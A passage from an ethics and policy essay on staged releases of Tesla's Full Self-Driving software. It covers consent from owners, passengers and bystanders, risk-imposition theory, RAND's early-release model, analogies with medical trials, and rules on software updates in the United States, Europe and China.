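The commission distinguished coercion, which involves a threat of harm, from undue influence, such as an excessive reward. Tesla didn't threaten anyone. In the first year, Tesla picked the testers itself and had no application form. From September 2021, other owners could press a button to request the beta.

Tesla owners were under some financial pressure to take part because, unlike research volunteers, who are sometimes paid, they had paid for the software they were testing. FSD cost $10,000 in 2021, and Tesla had been promising it since 2016. An owner who had paid years earlier could take the unfinished version or keep waiting for the finished one. That falls well short of coercion, but people find it hard to turn down something they have already paid so much for. The monthly subscription has eased this problem, since a subscriber who doesn't like the software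 can cancel and lose very little.

Status was a stronger influence on the first testers. Vice found that many of them mentioned their access first in their social media profiles, and most posted referral links that could earn them rewards such as free charging. Some also had YouTube channels that depended on early access to new software, which Tesla could revoke at any time. Most testers who declined interviews were afraid of losing access rather than being sued.

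This kind of influence probably harmed the testing more than it harmed the testers. They wanted to take part anyway, so their consent was real enough. But a tester who fears losing access has a reason not to report a fault, and other people rely on testers' reports when they decide whether to join. The commission admitted that nobody can say exactly where acceptable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. Choosing testers at random from the owners who apply would remove most of the problem, because access would no longer depend on pleasing the company.

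### Refusing an update or going back

A driver can withdraw from FSD by braking or by not switching it on, which is easier than withdrawing from most research trials. In 2022 an owner could also leave the programme by email.

Choosing between versions is harder. An owner can put off an update but normally can't undo it once it is installed. After the braking fault in version 10.3, Tesla itself put the cars back on the previous version. Tesla also packages its driving software with other changes to the car, so an owner who refuses a new FSD version may miss a security fix or an unrelated repair. An owner who trusted version 14 but doubts version 15 can therefore delay the whole package for a while, or install it and drive manually.

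Owners can still withdraw by driving manually, just as a patient who leaves a drug trial goes back to ordinary treatment and can't insist on an earlier formula of the drug. But manual driving may become less attractive with time. In the 2022 interviews, 19 drivers said that after using Autopilot they had lost some skill or felt uncomfortable driving a car without it. Letting owners keep the previous FSD version for a few weeks would give them a better choice, and the cars still running it could serve as a comparison group. Tesla would have to maintain two versions at once, which it already does during any staged rollout.

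### Passengers, borrowers and renters

The owner's consent doesn't cover everyone who uses the car. Passengers receive no email from Tesla and may not know that the software is steering. An adult who does know can ask the driver to turn it off, but most people accept a friend's driving without asking for details, so it seems reasonable to expect the driver to mention the new software and switch it off if anyone objects. Children can't make that decision. The Belmont Report requires permission from someone who will act in the interest of a person who can't consent. In a family car that means a parent, who may also be the enthusiast who wants to try the new version.

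People who borrow a car are in a worse position, because they supervise the system themselves. The email went to the owner, and Tesla calculated the Safety Score from the car's data, regardless of who was driving. A teenager who takes the family car may be supervising a build only a few days old without having read any warning or passed any check. A rental company may have agreed to Tesla's terms months before the customer arrives.

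A carmaker could solve most of this by asking each driver for consent instead of each owner. The car could keep an early build switched off until the driver has read a short warning and accepted it under their own profile. Borrowers could still use the owner's profile, but they would be ignoring an on-screen prompt to use their own. The simplest rule for rental cars is to leave them out of the early stages.

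### Is a clear warning enough?

Defenders of early access can reply that this standard of consent is too strict for a product for adults. The drivers have licences, they chose the feature, they can switch it off instantly, and Tesla told them plainly that it might fail at the worst moment. Society lets people buy motorcycles on far less information. The Belmont Report itself supports this view, since it defines respect for people partly as not obstructing their considered choices unless those choices clearly harm others. What is owed to people outside the car is a separate matter. Several early testers also seemed to understand the risk. ABC17 News quotes one who begged others online to be careful, and another who was nervous about many people getting the software.

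This argument is convincing for the testers of 2020 and 2021, as far as their own safety is concerned. Its weak point is that it assumes a driver who agrees to supervise the car is able to do so.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why that assumption often fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person who shares control with an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way. When something goes wrong, people hold the nearest operator responsible, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

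One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to take over without understanding what the plane was doing. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying time in highly automated aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take control, so only the pilots could be judged to have failed. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

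In what Elish calls the handoff problem, automation leaves people with less to do, so their attention drifts and their skills fade, and then they have to step in during an emergency, when the task is hardest. She contrasts Tesla with Google, which changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding it couldn't reasonably solve the problem. Tesla kept drivers as supervisors and told them they remained responsible.

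On this view, a driver can understand the warning, sincerely promise to pay constant attention, and still fail, because few people can watch a nearly faultless machine for months without losing concentration. The maker has good reason to expect this, so the driver's agreement does more to assign blame than to prevent a crash. Within days of Herzberg's death, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

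Elish writes about how people assign blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. She doesn't think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

The argument also doesn't excuse every driver. Someone who hangs a weight on the steering wheel or covers the camera has given up control that they did have, and deserves much of the blame. The argument applies much better to the red-light crashes that NHTSA is investigating. If a waiting car moves off too suddenly for an attentive person to stop it, the driver's promise to supervise can't cover that error. Between these cases are drivers whose attention has slipped after the car drove well for months. They share responsibility with a maker that knew this would happen and could have designed the car to detect it.

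All of this applies to any level 2 system, not just early releases. It applies less to the testers of 2021, who held the wheel and expected mistakes, than to someone who gets version 15 after a year without a close call. Tesla can therefore rely on a warning and the owner's consent to cover some of the risk in an early release, particularly the risk of unknown faults that an alert driver can correct. For faults that happen too fast for a driver to correct, or that appear after the driver has relaxed, it needs better software and better driver monitoring, because more warnings won't make drivers react faster.

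## What is owed to road users who never agreed?

Tesla at least warned owners before their cars ran FSD Beta. Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Consumer Reports in 2021 that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers "are unaware that they are in the presence of a test vehicle" and haven't consented to the risk. They can avoid it only by staying off the street. William Wallace, who manages safety policy at the magazine, worried that without sensible rules some companies would treat public roads as private proving grounds.

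Critics had made the same complaint since the first release. In October 2020, Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* described everyone sharing the road as an unwitting subject of Tesla's experiment. It quoted Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of driverless-car companies, nonprofits and academics, which said it was dangerous to let untrained consumers validate beta software on public roads. Driverless-car companies also tested on public roads without pedestrians' consent, but they used trained drivers, so the coalition's complaint was more about who supervised the software than about consent.

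### Nobody asks permission to drive

The usual reply is that nobody consents to learner drivers or worn tyres either. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, argues more generally that although his driving exposes each pedestrian he passes to a tiny risk of death, none of them has a right to be asked first. He imagines that staying at home would slightly raise the risk of his floor collapsing onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour could each veto the option that endangers them, he could neither go out nor stay in. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, likewise argues that a rule requiring actual consent would let anyone in town forbid anyone else to drive there.

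Individual consent can't be the standard for every risk, but that doesn't make every risk acceptable. Societies restrict even familiar risks such as learner drivers and worn tyres. Learners usually need an experienced driver beside them, and the law sets a minimum tread depth for tyres. A fault in a new build of driving software can cause the same mistake in every car that has it, whereas a learner's bad habit affects only one car.

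### When is an imposed risk fair?

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed deciding who should pay after an accident by comparing the risks that the two parties imposed on each other. If two planes collide in mid-air, the pilots endangered each other about equally. If a plane crashes into a house, the pilot endangered the residents, who posed no comparable risk to him. In the second case he owes them compensation, unless he has an excuse, even if the flight was useful to society.

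Motorists endanger one another about equally as long as the new software and its supervisor drive roughly as well as most people. A cyclist endangers a motorist much less than the motorist endangers her, whether a person or software is steering the car. Under Fletcher's test, she would have a strong claim to compensation if an early version of the software injured her, but she would have much the same claim if an ordinary driver did. The test therefore gives her no special objection to a staged rollout.

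Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care whether a risk is mutual. He gives more weight to how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. These considerations single out early software, because the carmaker could test for longer or start with fewer cars, while a cyclist can do little to avoid the risk except stay at home. Most of the early benefit also goes to the carmaker and the owner.

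Hansson similarly worries that if we add up everyone's risks and benefits, a large enough gain for some people would justify almost any harm to others. His example is a polluting factory in Sweden that benefits the whole country, while the people living next to it bear all of the health risk and get only a small share of the benefit. He starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

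Ordinary driving arguably passes this test for most people, since pedestrians also ride in cars and buses and have things delivered. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, which helps show whether a rollout passes too. The driver does all three. The carmaker's managers decide and benefit, but bear no more of the risk than anyone else on the road. A cyclist bears the risk but has no part in the decision. She benefits only if the software eventually makes her streets safer, and she gets no benefit if an early version kills her.

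### The argument from lives saved

Supporters of early release expect the software to make streets much safer, and say that more people will die if release is delayed. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tested this idea in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study for RAND. Their model, explained in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), estimates road deaths with and without driverless cars. It uses assumptions about how safe the cars are when they go on sale, how quickly they improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much people drive and whether human driving gets safer. Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 possible futures, including these two for the United States.

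| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In all 500 futures RAND modeled, early release saved more lives in the long run. But the model only calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions. As RAND makes clear, it doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

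The case for early release depends mostly on two of those assumptions. One is that the cars improve a lot. If the cars released early had stayed only 10% safer, they would have saved very roughly 125,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than the late release. The other is that early release causes the improvement. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect by 2035 without customers, they could wait until then to sell them.

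The other assumption is that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale. In the US in 2013, about 11 people died for every billion miles driven. Over that distance, a system that is 10% safer would prevent about one of those deaths, and a system that is 10% more dangerous would add about one. Supporters could still defend the more dangerous system on the grounds that it would save more people later. But they would then be accepting the deaths of pedestrians today in order to save other people, which is the kind of trade Hansson objects to.

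Customers supervising FSD don't clearly meet either condition. RAND modelled cars that drive themselves, while a cyclist near a car using FSD depends on both the software and the person supervising it. Early testers had to correct the software so often that on its own it was plainly worse than a person. It has improved a lot since then, and Tesla claims that supervised FSD is several times safer than human driving. Even if that is true on average, it is little evidence of how safe a new build is in its first two weeks. RAND also notes that there is no accepted method for showing that a car is safer than a human driver.

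It is easier to believe that FSD improves through use, since Tesla learns from its customers' cars. But Tesla can gather some of the same data in shadow mode or from people driving by hand. Drivers' attention also fades, which could cancel out the improvement.

The argument against delay is also much stronger when the delay is twenty years than when it is two weeks. Suppose a carmaker tries a new version in 10,000 cars for two weeks while 490,000 others wait. If each waiting car drives 30 miles a day, together they cover about 206 million miles, with about 2.2 deaths at the 2013 rate. If the new version is 10% safer, the delay leads to about 0.2 additional deaths on average. If it is 10% more dangerous, the delay prevents about 0.2 deaths on average, and it could prevent many more if the version has a serious fault.

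Early caution may even speed up adoption. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the whole industry. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021) similarly argue in *Self-Driving Vehicles* that a low tolerance for accidents with driverless cars may delay systems that would greatly reduce the risk of accidents.

Kalra, who worked on the RAND study, was married to the president and co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving start-up. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work. The study's arithmetic doesn't depend on the relationship, but someone with other interests might have explored more pessimistic scenarios.

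### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study could harm people who haven't joined it. In 2016, US scientists considered infecting healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help find a vaccine. The volunteers might pass the virus to others through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. A panel reviewing the idea for the National Institutes of Health concluded that risks to outsiders would be reasonable only if researchers could reduce them to "near-zero", because outsiders generally can't know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. The agency put the trial on hold.

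Members of the panel later argued that research rules deal poorly with such cases. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) propose that research funding agencies look for studies with substantial risks to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and for studies whose risks are contentious and whose value to society depends heavily on circumstances. Outside specialists would then publish an opinion on whether such a study should go ahead and with what precautions. Seema Shah explains in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that ethics committees currently protect only the people in the study, and that "no one is on the hook" for everyone else.

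A cyclist beside a car that suddenly swerves can't protect herself either. The panel's standard of near-zero risk needs adjusting for traffic, though, because even an ordinary car poses more risk than that. A fairer version would require the new software to add almost no risk compared with the same owner driving the same car without it. Shah's proposal also relies on an outside funder to order the review. Carmakers pay for their own rollouts, so a regulator would have to order it instead.

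### A rollout in one city

Some medical trials treat whole communities, so researchers can't get consent from everyone who might be affected. They might run an anti-smoking campaign in randomly chosen towns and compare them with other towns. Even people travelling through would see the advertisements. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives 15 recommendations for such trials. Carmakers could borrow several of them if, for example, they sent a new software build to 10,000 cars in a city of 300,000 people and monitored the cars for two weeks.

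The statement counts people as participants if researchers intend the treatment for them, directly target their surroundings, interact with them to collect data, or obtain identifiable private information about them. The drivers clearly qualify, and the maker should ask for their consent because it can easily do so.

A cyclist probably doesn't count as a research participant, because the software affects her surroundings without being aimed at her. Under the statement, patients whose doctors receive new training in a trial aren't participants either, partly because the doctors must still act in their patients' interests. A driver has a comparable duty to watch out for the cyclist. But the comparison fails if the car moves too suddenly for the driver to correct it, because the cyclist then has neither the driver's protection nor the protections owed to a participant.

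If the maker treated her as a participant anyway, an ethics committee could waive her consent only if the study were infeasible without the waiver and posed no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. Nobody could ask 300,000 residents and all their visitors for consent, so the rollout meets the feasibility condition, at least for faults that the maker can't find on a closed track or in shadow mode.

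Whether the risk is minimal depends on the build. In one fortnight the cars would drive 4.2 million miles, with about 0.05 expected deaths at the 2013 rate. A build with twice that rate would add another 0.05. Even if all the victims lived in the city, the added risk to each resident would be about 1 in 6.5 million. Hansson reports that the risks of death most often proposed as too small to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, though he stresses that these figures describe what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable. So a waiver seems defensible for one fortnight. If the maker sent out an equally bad build every fortnight for a year, the added risk to each resident would be about 1 in 250,000, which is harder to dismiss.

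The researcher has to show that the risk is minimal before the study begins. A maker could probably show this for a small patch, but it would be much harder for a new neural network, whose crash rate could be far more than double the old network's.

The statement also has rules for gatekeepers, the people or bodies that speak for a community. A mayor can't consent for individual residents, because they can decide for themselves and the mayor doesn't know what each of them values. But if a trial may substantially affect the city, researchers should get the mayor's permission for the city as a whole, provided the office has that authority and residents recognise it. A new driving system would probably affect a city that much if it were in ten thousand cars, but probably not if it were in fifty.

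Researchers should also consult residents, for instance through public meetings or an advisory board, though researchers may reject the advice if they have good reasons. They can hand out leaflets as a sign of respect, but the statement says leaflets don't count as consent. It also asks researchers to consider extra protection for vulnerable people, who here would include children near schools.

Steel thinks asking separately for a community's permission is usually unnecessary. In a democracy, people decide through their government what others may do in their streets, so anyone who follows the law already has it. That is convincing where officials examine the software before customers may use it, as they do in Europe, but less so where officials have only let the release happen. When FSD Beta came out in 2020, NHTSA said it had been briefed on the feature and would monitor it closely. Steel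 accepts that consulting a community can improve the quality of its permission, especially where its institutions work poorly.

The Ottawa rules also have critics. Goldstein and colleagues (2025) identified 24 gaps in them and called for an update. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* argues that there is little wrong with randomising the order in which sites get a programme, if all of them will get it anyway but can't get it at once. That is a good defence of researchers who evaluate someone else's programme, but a carmaker itself decides to release the software, so it has to justify the release as well as the order.

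### What people in Pittsburgh thought

Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with safety drivers aboard. Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH), a local advocacy group for cyclists and pedestrians, then asked people how they felt about sharing the streets with self-driving cars. BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) reports 1,119 replies, 321 of them from the group's donors. About 10% of the donors disapproved of using the city as a test site, compared with 16% of other respondents who had encountered the cars and about 20% of those who hadn't.

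Before BikePGH's next survey, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. About 37% of respondents said her death had worsened their opinion of sharing the road with automated cars, though many blamed Uber more than the technology. About 70% still approved of the testing in Pittsburgh, and 19% disapproved (*AV Survey Results 2019*, 2019). In both surveys, respondents felt safer around the test cars than around human drivers.

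They cared a lot about information. In 2019 they split evenly between "yes", "no" and "not sure" on whether to limit the cars to 25 mph in autonomous mode. But they overwhelmingly wanted companies to report incidents to the authorities, even incidents that don't require a police report. Before the first survey, people had complained to BikePGH that they had nowhere to give feedback on the cars or on being part of a potentially dangerous experiment. One cyclist said that a test car's mirror had hit them and that Uber denied it.

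These results are encouraging for carmakers, but 70% approval doesn't mean that the 19% who disapproved have consented. The respondents were volunteers, and nearly half of the 795 in 2019 said they were BikePGH members. The surveys were also about company cars with professional safety drivers, so they don't show that people would accept customers in the same role. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analyses survey data from more than 1,200 Pittsburgh pedestrians and cyclists and finds that views of the technology differ between demographic groups, so a favourable average could hide a group that feels much less safe.

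### Substitutes for consent

A carmaker could give public notice of a new software build, including roughly how many cars will have it and where people can report problems. This would work well for a rollout in a single city, such as XPeng's pilot in Guangzhou. Tesla's first waves are so scattered that it would have to post notices almost everywhere, and people who read them still wouldn't know when to be careful. Public notice also doesn't give anyone a way to decline.

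The contact address may be the most useful part, because local people can report problems that an engineer in another city might never think of. On Railroad Street in Pittsburgh, cyclists have to turn sharply to cross some slanting railway tracks set into the street at a right angle, and a few told BikePGH that Argo AI's test cars hadn't given them enough room.

Marking the cars would at least tell people which ones are running early software. BikePGH recommended that test cars and their companies be easy to identify. But a marking makes pedestrians partly responsible for avoiding a risk that someone else created, and it can change how people behave. Some cyclists in the 2019 survey rode extra carefully around test cars, while others tested how the cars would react. Either behavior would make results from the first wave less reliable for predicting how the software performs once people stop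 noticing the cars. Owners might also dislike having their car marked as a test vehicle. A small light that comes on only while the early software is driving would be less intrusive, but a pedestrian might not see it in time.

Requiring local permission would give residents some influence through the people they elected. However, a mayor who wants jobs and investment may agree too readily, and many respondents in Pittsburgh welcomed the new industry. If wealthy towns refused and poorer ones accepted, the risk would also fall unfairly on the poorer ones. Private cars often cross city limits, so the maker would have to switch the software off at the boundary. *The Ethics of Autonomous Car Testing* (Ionescu, 2021) reports that Reimer and the philosopher Nicholas Evans would prefer a national body similar to the Food and Drug Administration. That would avoid differing local rules but give each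 city less say. Evans thinks the benefits of more oversight would outweigh any slowdown in testing.

Limiting where and how fast a car drives itself reduces the danger itself, unlike notices and markings. A car at 25 mph has about 39% of the energy it has at 40 mph, and its driver has more time to react. BikePGH wanted a 25 mph limit in autonomous mode within the city and no autonomous driving in active school zones. The main drawback is that the maker learns little about the streets and speeds it leaves out, so later customers are the first to meet any faults there. A slow car can also provoke other drivers, as one respondent noticed in 2017. And if the software hands over control at the edge of a school zone, an inattentive driver has to take over just where children are crossing. The maker can manage these problems by raising the limits in steps and warning drivers well before a handover.

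If a car running an early build injures someone outside it, guaranteed compensation would require the carmaker to pay them without proof that the software or the driver was at fault. Fletcher and Slavny would both have reasons to support this, and van de Poel includes compensation among his conditions. It would also make the exchange fairer in Hansson's sense, because the people who profit from early release would bear more of its cost. But money can't make up for a death, and a rich company might accept the payments and still release software too soon. That is a good reason to combine compensation with limits on where and at what speed early builds can be used.

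The maker and the victim might also disagree about whether the software was driving. The simplest solution is for the maker to cover every crash involving a car with an early build, even if a person was steering. The maker would then pay for some crashes that the software didn't cause, and would probably pass the cost on to its early access users. That seems fair, since they wanted the software early.

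## What does the law require before and after a rollout?

Suppose a carmaker has retrained the part of its level 2 system that handles red lights, and wants to send the new version to 10,000 cars this week and to the rest next month. In the United States it can do that without telling any authority. In Europe it first has to work out whether the change affects anything an authority has approved, and this one almost certainly does. In China it has to file the update with two agencies and may need a permit.

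### The United States

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers self-certify, meaning they declare that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA checks afterwards by testing some cars and investigating complaints. The standards cover things like brakes, airbags and headlights, but none specifies how a level 2 system must behave at a red light. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to certify that behavior or get NHTSA's approval before sending an update that changes it.

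The maker's duties begin when it finds a safety defect. It has five working days to notify NHTSA, and must then tell the owners and repair the fault free of charge. These duties apply even if the repair is an over-the-air update that owners barely notice. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had filed no recall notice after sending cars an update that helped Autopilot recognise the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. Later that month, version 10.3 of FSD Beta made cars brake for no reason, and this time Tesla filed a recall notice.

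NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and ask for a recall. If the maker refuses, the agency can order one after giving the maker a chance to respond, and the maker can fight the order in court. Makers usually give in before the agency issues an order, as Tesla did with its February 2023 FSD recall.

To object to a rollout, NHTSA has to show a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Software isn't defective just because hardly anyone has tried it, so the agency can't object to a first wave only because it is large or comes after little testing. Much of the evidence of a defect comes from customers who already have the software.

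The American system makes repairs quick because a maker can send out a fix first and file the paperwork afterwards, as Tesla did with version 10.3.

### Does customer testing need a permit?

Several states regulate the testing of automated vehicles, even though the federal government doesn't license it. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test automated vehicles on public roads, and must train its test drivers and carry $5 million of insurance. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars weren't autonomous because a person was monitoring them. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations about a week later, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

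Tesla has relied on a similar argument for FSD, with more success. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, published in December 2021, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that this argument should have failed for Tesla too. California's law covers technology that is capable of driving without a person controlling or monitoring it. If that meant only technology that can already do so safely, no car with a safety driver would qualify, and the state's rules for testing with a driver would apply to nothing. Smith therefore concludes that the law must include systems that can drive themselves, but not yet safely. He compares them to children who can drive a car, but not safely, and acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

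He separates a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He agrees with Tesla that FSD is functionally a level 2 system. But Tesla announced a higher goal through the name, and by calling the system "beta" it showed that it was still working towards that goal. In its warning to customers, Tesla also asked them to do roughly what California expects of a test driver.

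Three months earlier, the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman had reached a harsher conclusion in *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, published in JURIST. They started from SAE's 2021 standard for levels of automation, under which a feature's level depends on what the maker designs it to do. A level 4 design is therefore still level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

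Widen and Koopman then asked whether Tesla's customers were legally test drivers. California lets a maker use employees, contractors and "designees" as test drivers, but a designee drives the maker's car, and these customers drove their own. On that reading, Tesla was deploying an autonomous vehicle rather than testing one. Deployment needs a different permit, and Tesla didn't seem to have applied for it. Under Smith's reading, Tesla would have had to train its testers, whereas under Widen and Koopman's it would have had to stop the releases until the DMV approved them.

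Smith notes that the version of the SAE standard cited in the DMV's regulations didn't contain the passage saying that a test driver's supervision doesn't lower a system's level of automation. This is a bigger problem for their argument than for his. A test of design intent also creates an odd incentive for companies to keep quiet about their ambitions, because a company that publicizes them would need a permit while a quieter rival with the same software wouldn't.

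Tesla's defence was that FSD was a level 2 system. Its letters to the DMV in late 2020 described what FSD could do at the time and what a "final release" would be, but Widen and Koopman found no clear statement in them that the beta itself was level 2. They also thought Tesla couldn't deny that it was aiming for level 4 without admitting that it had misled its buyers.

The DMV let the classification stand but challenged Tesla's advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver assistance deceptively. It dropped a threatened suspension of Tesla's sales licence after the company changed its wording. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 that would have required safety assessments from makers of highly automated vehicles, but the Senate never passed it. House members introduced a successor in early 2026 that would require a written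 safety case for automated driving systems (levels 3 to 5). Neither requirement was aimed at level 2 systems.

Part of the 2021 case is weaker now, because Tesla no longer calls FSD a beta and most of its users are ordinary subscribers instead of chosen testers. Version 15 strengthens another part. Tesla ran an early build in robotaxis with nobody supervising before it gave the software to private owners, so it evidently thinks the software can drive alone in some places. Tesla can still reply that it requires a driver to supervise the private version, and so far that has been enough.

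### What Europe checks before an update

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a car, and driver assistance needs approval too. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 such approvals a year for complete vehicles and components. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations forum in Geneva. The EU, Britain and Japan apply them, but the United States and China haven't joined the agreement behind them.

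UN Regulation 156 covers every kind of software update. An authority first audits the maker's procedures for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker has to record which cars will get it, check that it works with their hardware, and assess whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the maker has to go back to the authority before releasing the update.

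If an update fails, the car must also return to the previous version or put itself in a safe state. Before the update, the owner must receive information that includes its purpose, what it changes and how long it takes. The regulation doesn't require the maker to start with a few cars. An update could satisfy all of the rules on installation even if it were installed on every car in Europe in one night and the cars then drove badly.

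The maker in the example would assess its own red-light update first, but the authority would also have to review it because it changes how an approved system drives. A patch that removes a purple tint from the screen probably wouldn't need that review. For changes between these two, the maker has some room to decide what counts as minor, though the authority can inspect its records later.

UN Regulation 171 covers level 2 systems. The UN forum adopted it in March 2024 and revised it a year later. It sets rules for what the system may do, how it interacts with the driver and how it responds to failures, and it covers test methods and monitoring after sale. The maker must show, among other things, that the system checks whether the driver is paying attention and that the driver can always override it.

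According to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a German trade press article, Tesla's hands-off system, FSD, doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, so Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's approval law. Article 39 covers new technology that the existing rules don't allow. The maker must explain which rules its technology conflicts with, describe the effects on safety, and present test results showing that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Ford had used the same procedure for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway driving system.

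### One approval, then eleven more

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, the first approval in Europe, after more than 18 months of tests and analysis, according to Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026). Tesla had issued a call to action in 2025 to speed up the approval. RDW replied that this would not change the schedule, and that it would approve the system only when Tesla had convincingly demonstrated its safety.

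RDW also warned against comparing the European version with the American one, because the software and its functions differ. That limits how much a European regulator can learn from the American record, whether good or bad.

The Dutch approval was provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Under Article 39, other countries can choose to accept such an approval while they wait for an EU-wide decision. Lithuania did so in May and Estonia on 29 May, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, an article from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels. In Belgium, the Flemish mobility minister first authorised about 5,000 kilometres of tests. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a dangerous error would show only that such errors happen less often than about once per 1,000 miles. The tests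 could have revealed trouble with Flemish road signs, but not much about crashes.

Italy gave provisional approval to Tesla's assisted-driving system on 20 November. Its transport minister, Matteo Salvini, said the ministry had carefully checked the system's technical feasibility and was acting ahead of the EU's decision, according to Sky TG24's *Tesla, da Mit ok a omologazione provvisoria sistema guida assistita* (2026). Twelve countries had now approved the system, and Italy was by far the largest. By then, Europeans had driven more than 200 million kilometres (about 124 million miles) with it. That is less than half of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for a basic comparison with human drivers.

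The country-by-country approvals worked a bit like a staged rollout, with the Netherlands going first. Other governments could watch what happened there, and some asked for changes. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France was among the most vocal, raising concerns about speed and driver monitoring. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the monitoring and reduced how far above the speed limit a driver could set the system, from 50% to 10%. Jakobi adds that this setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that the driver has to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

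These changes came after Dutch customers already had the system. RDW had examined it for a year and a half and still approved a version that other governments considered too permissive, so a maker's choice of approval authority can matter a great deal.

A committee of the member states is due to vote on 15 December. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France's transport minister said on 4 December that France will vote in favour. If the twelve countries that have approved the system also vote in favour, the total would be thirteen countries with about 44% of the population. Adding Germany would bring it to fourteen countries and about 62%, so Tesla would still need at least one more country. According to Jakobi, the Commission says further technical changes are necessary before approval.

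An EU-wide approval would last at least three years. If the Commission formally refuses one, the Dutch approval ends six months later, along with the national permissions that depend on it. Cars that Tesla built under the provisional approval could still be sold in the countries that had accepted it. That rule makes sense for an unusual headlamp, which is hard to replace, but it is poorly suited to a feature that the maker can switch off remotely.

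### An objection to the procedure

The vote will also affect carmakers other than Tesla. If the committee votes yes, Article 40 obliges the Commission to start adapting the rules to the new technology, in this case by proposing changes to Regulation 171. ETSC argues in a letter of complaint, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, that this turns a decision about one product into a major policy decision. The committee meets in private, and outside groups have no formal opportunity to ask questions or present evidence.

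ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) calls the committee unelected. That is a little unfair, since its members represent national governments, most of which answer to elected parliaments. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because cyclists in the Netherlands or Italy can't judge how well the authority acted on their behalf without seeing the evidence. France has asked Tesla to monitor the rollout on French roads more closely and attend promptly to drivers' feedback, but that doesn't give pedestrians a say.

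### China's notice on updates

China's rules treat an over-the-air update as a matter for the authorities in its own right. On 25 February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles recalls, issued a joint notice on driver assistance and updates. The law firm CMS summarises it in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. What a maker has to do depends on the kind of update:

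| Update | What the maker needs |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | A filing with both agencies |
| Changes the main technical parameters | A permit for the changed product, then a filing |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | A permit under the rules on product admission |
| Repairs a defect | Compliance with the recall rules; the maker must also stop making and selling the defective cars at once |

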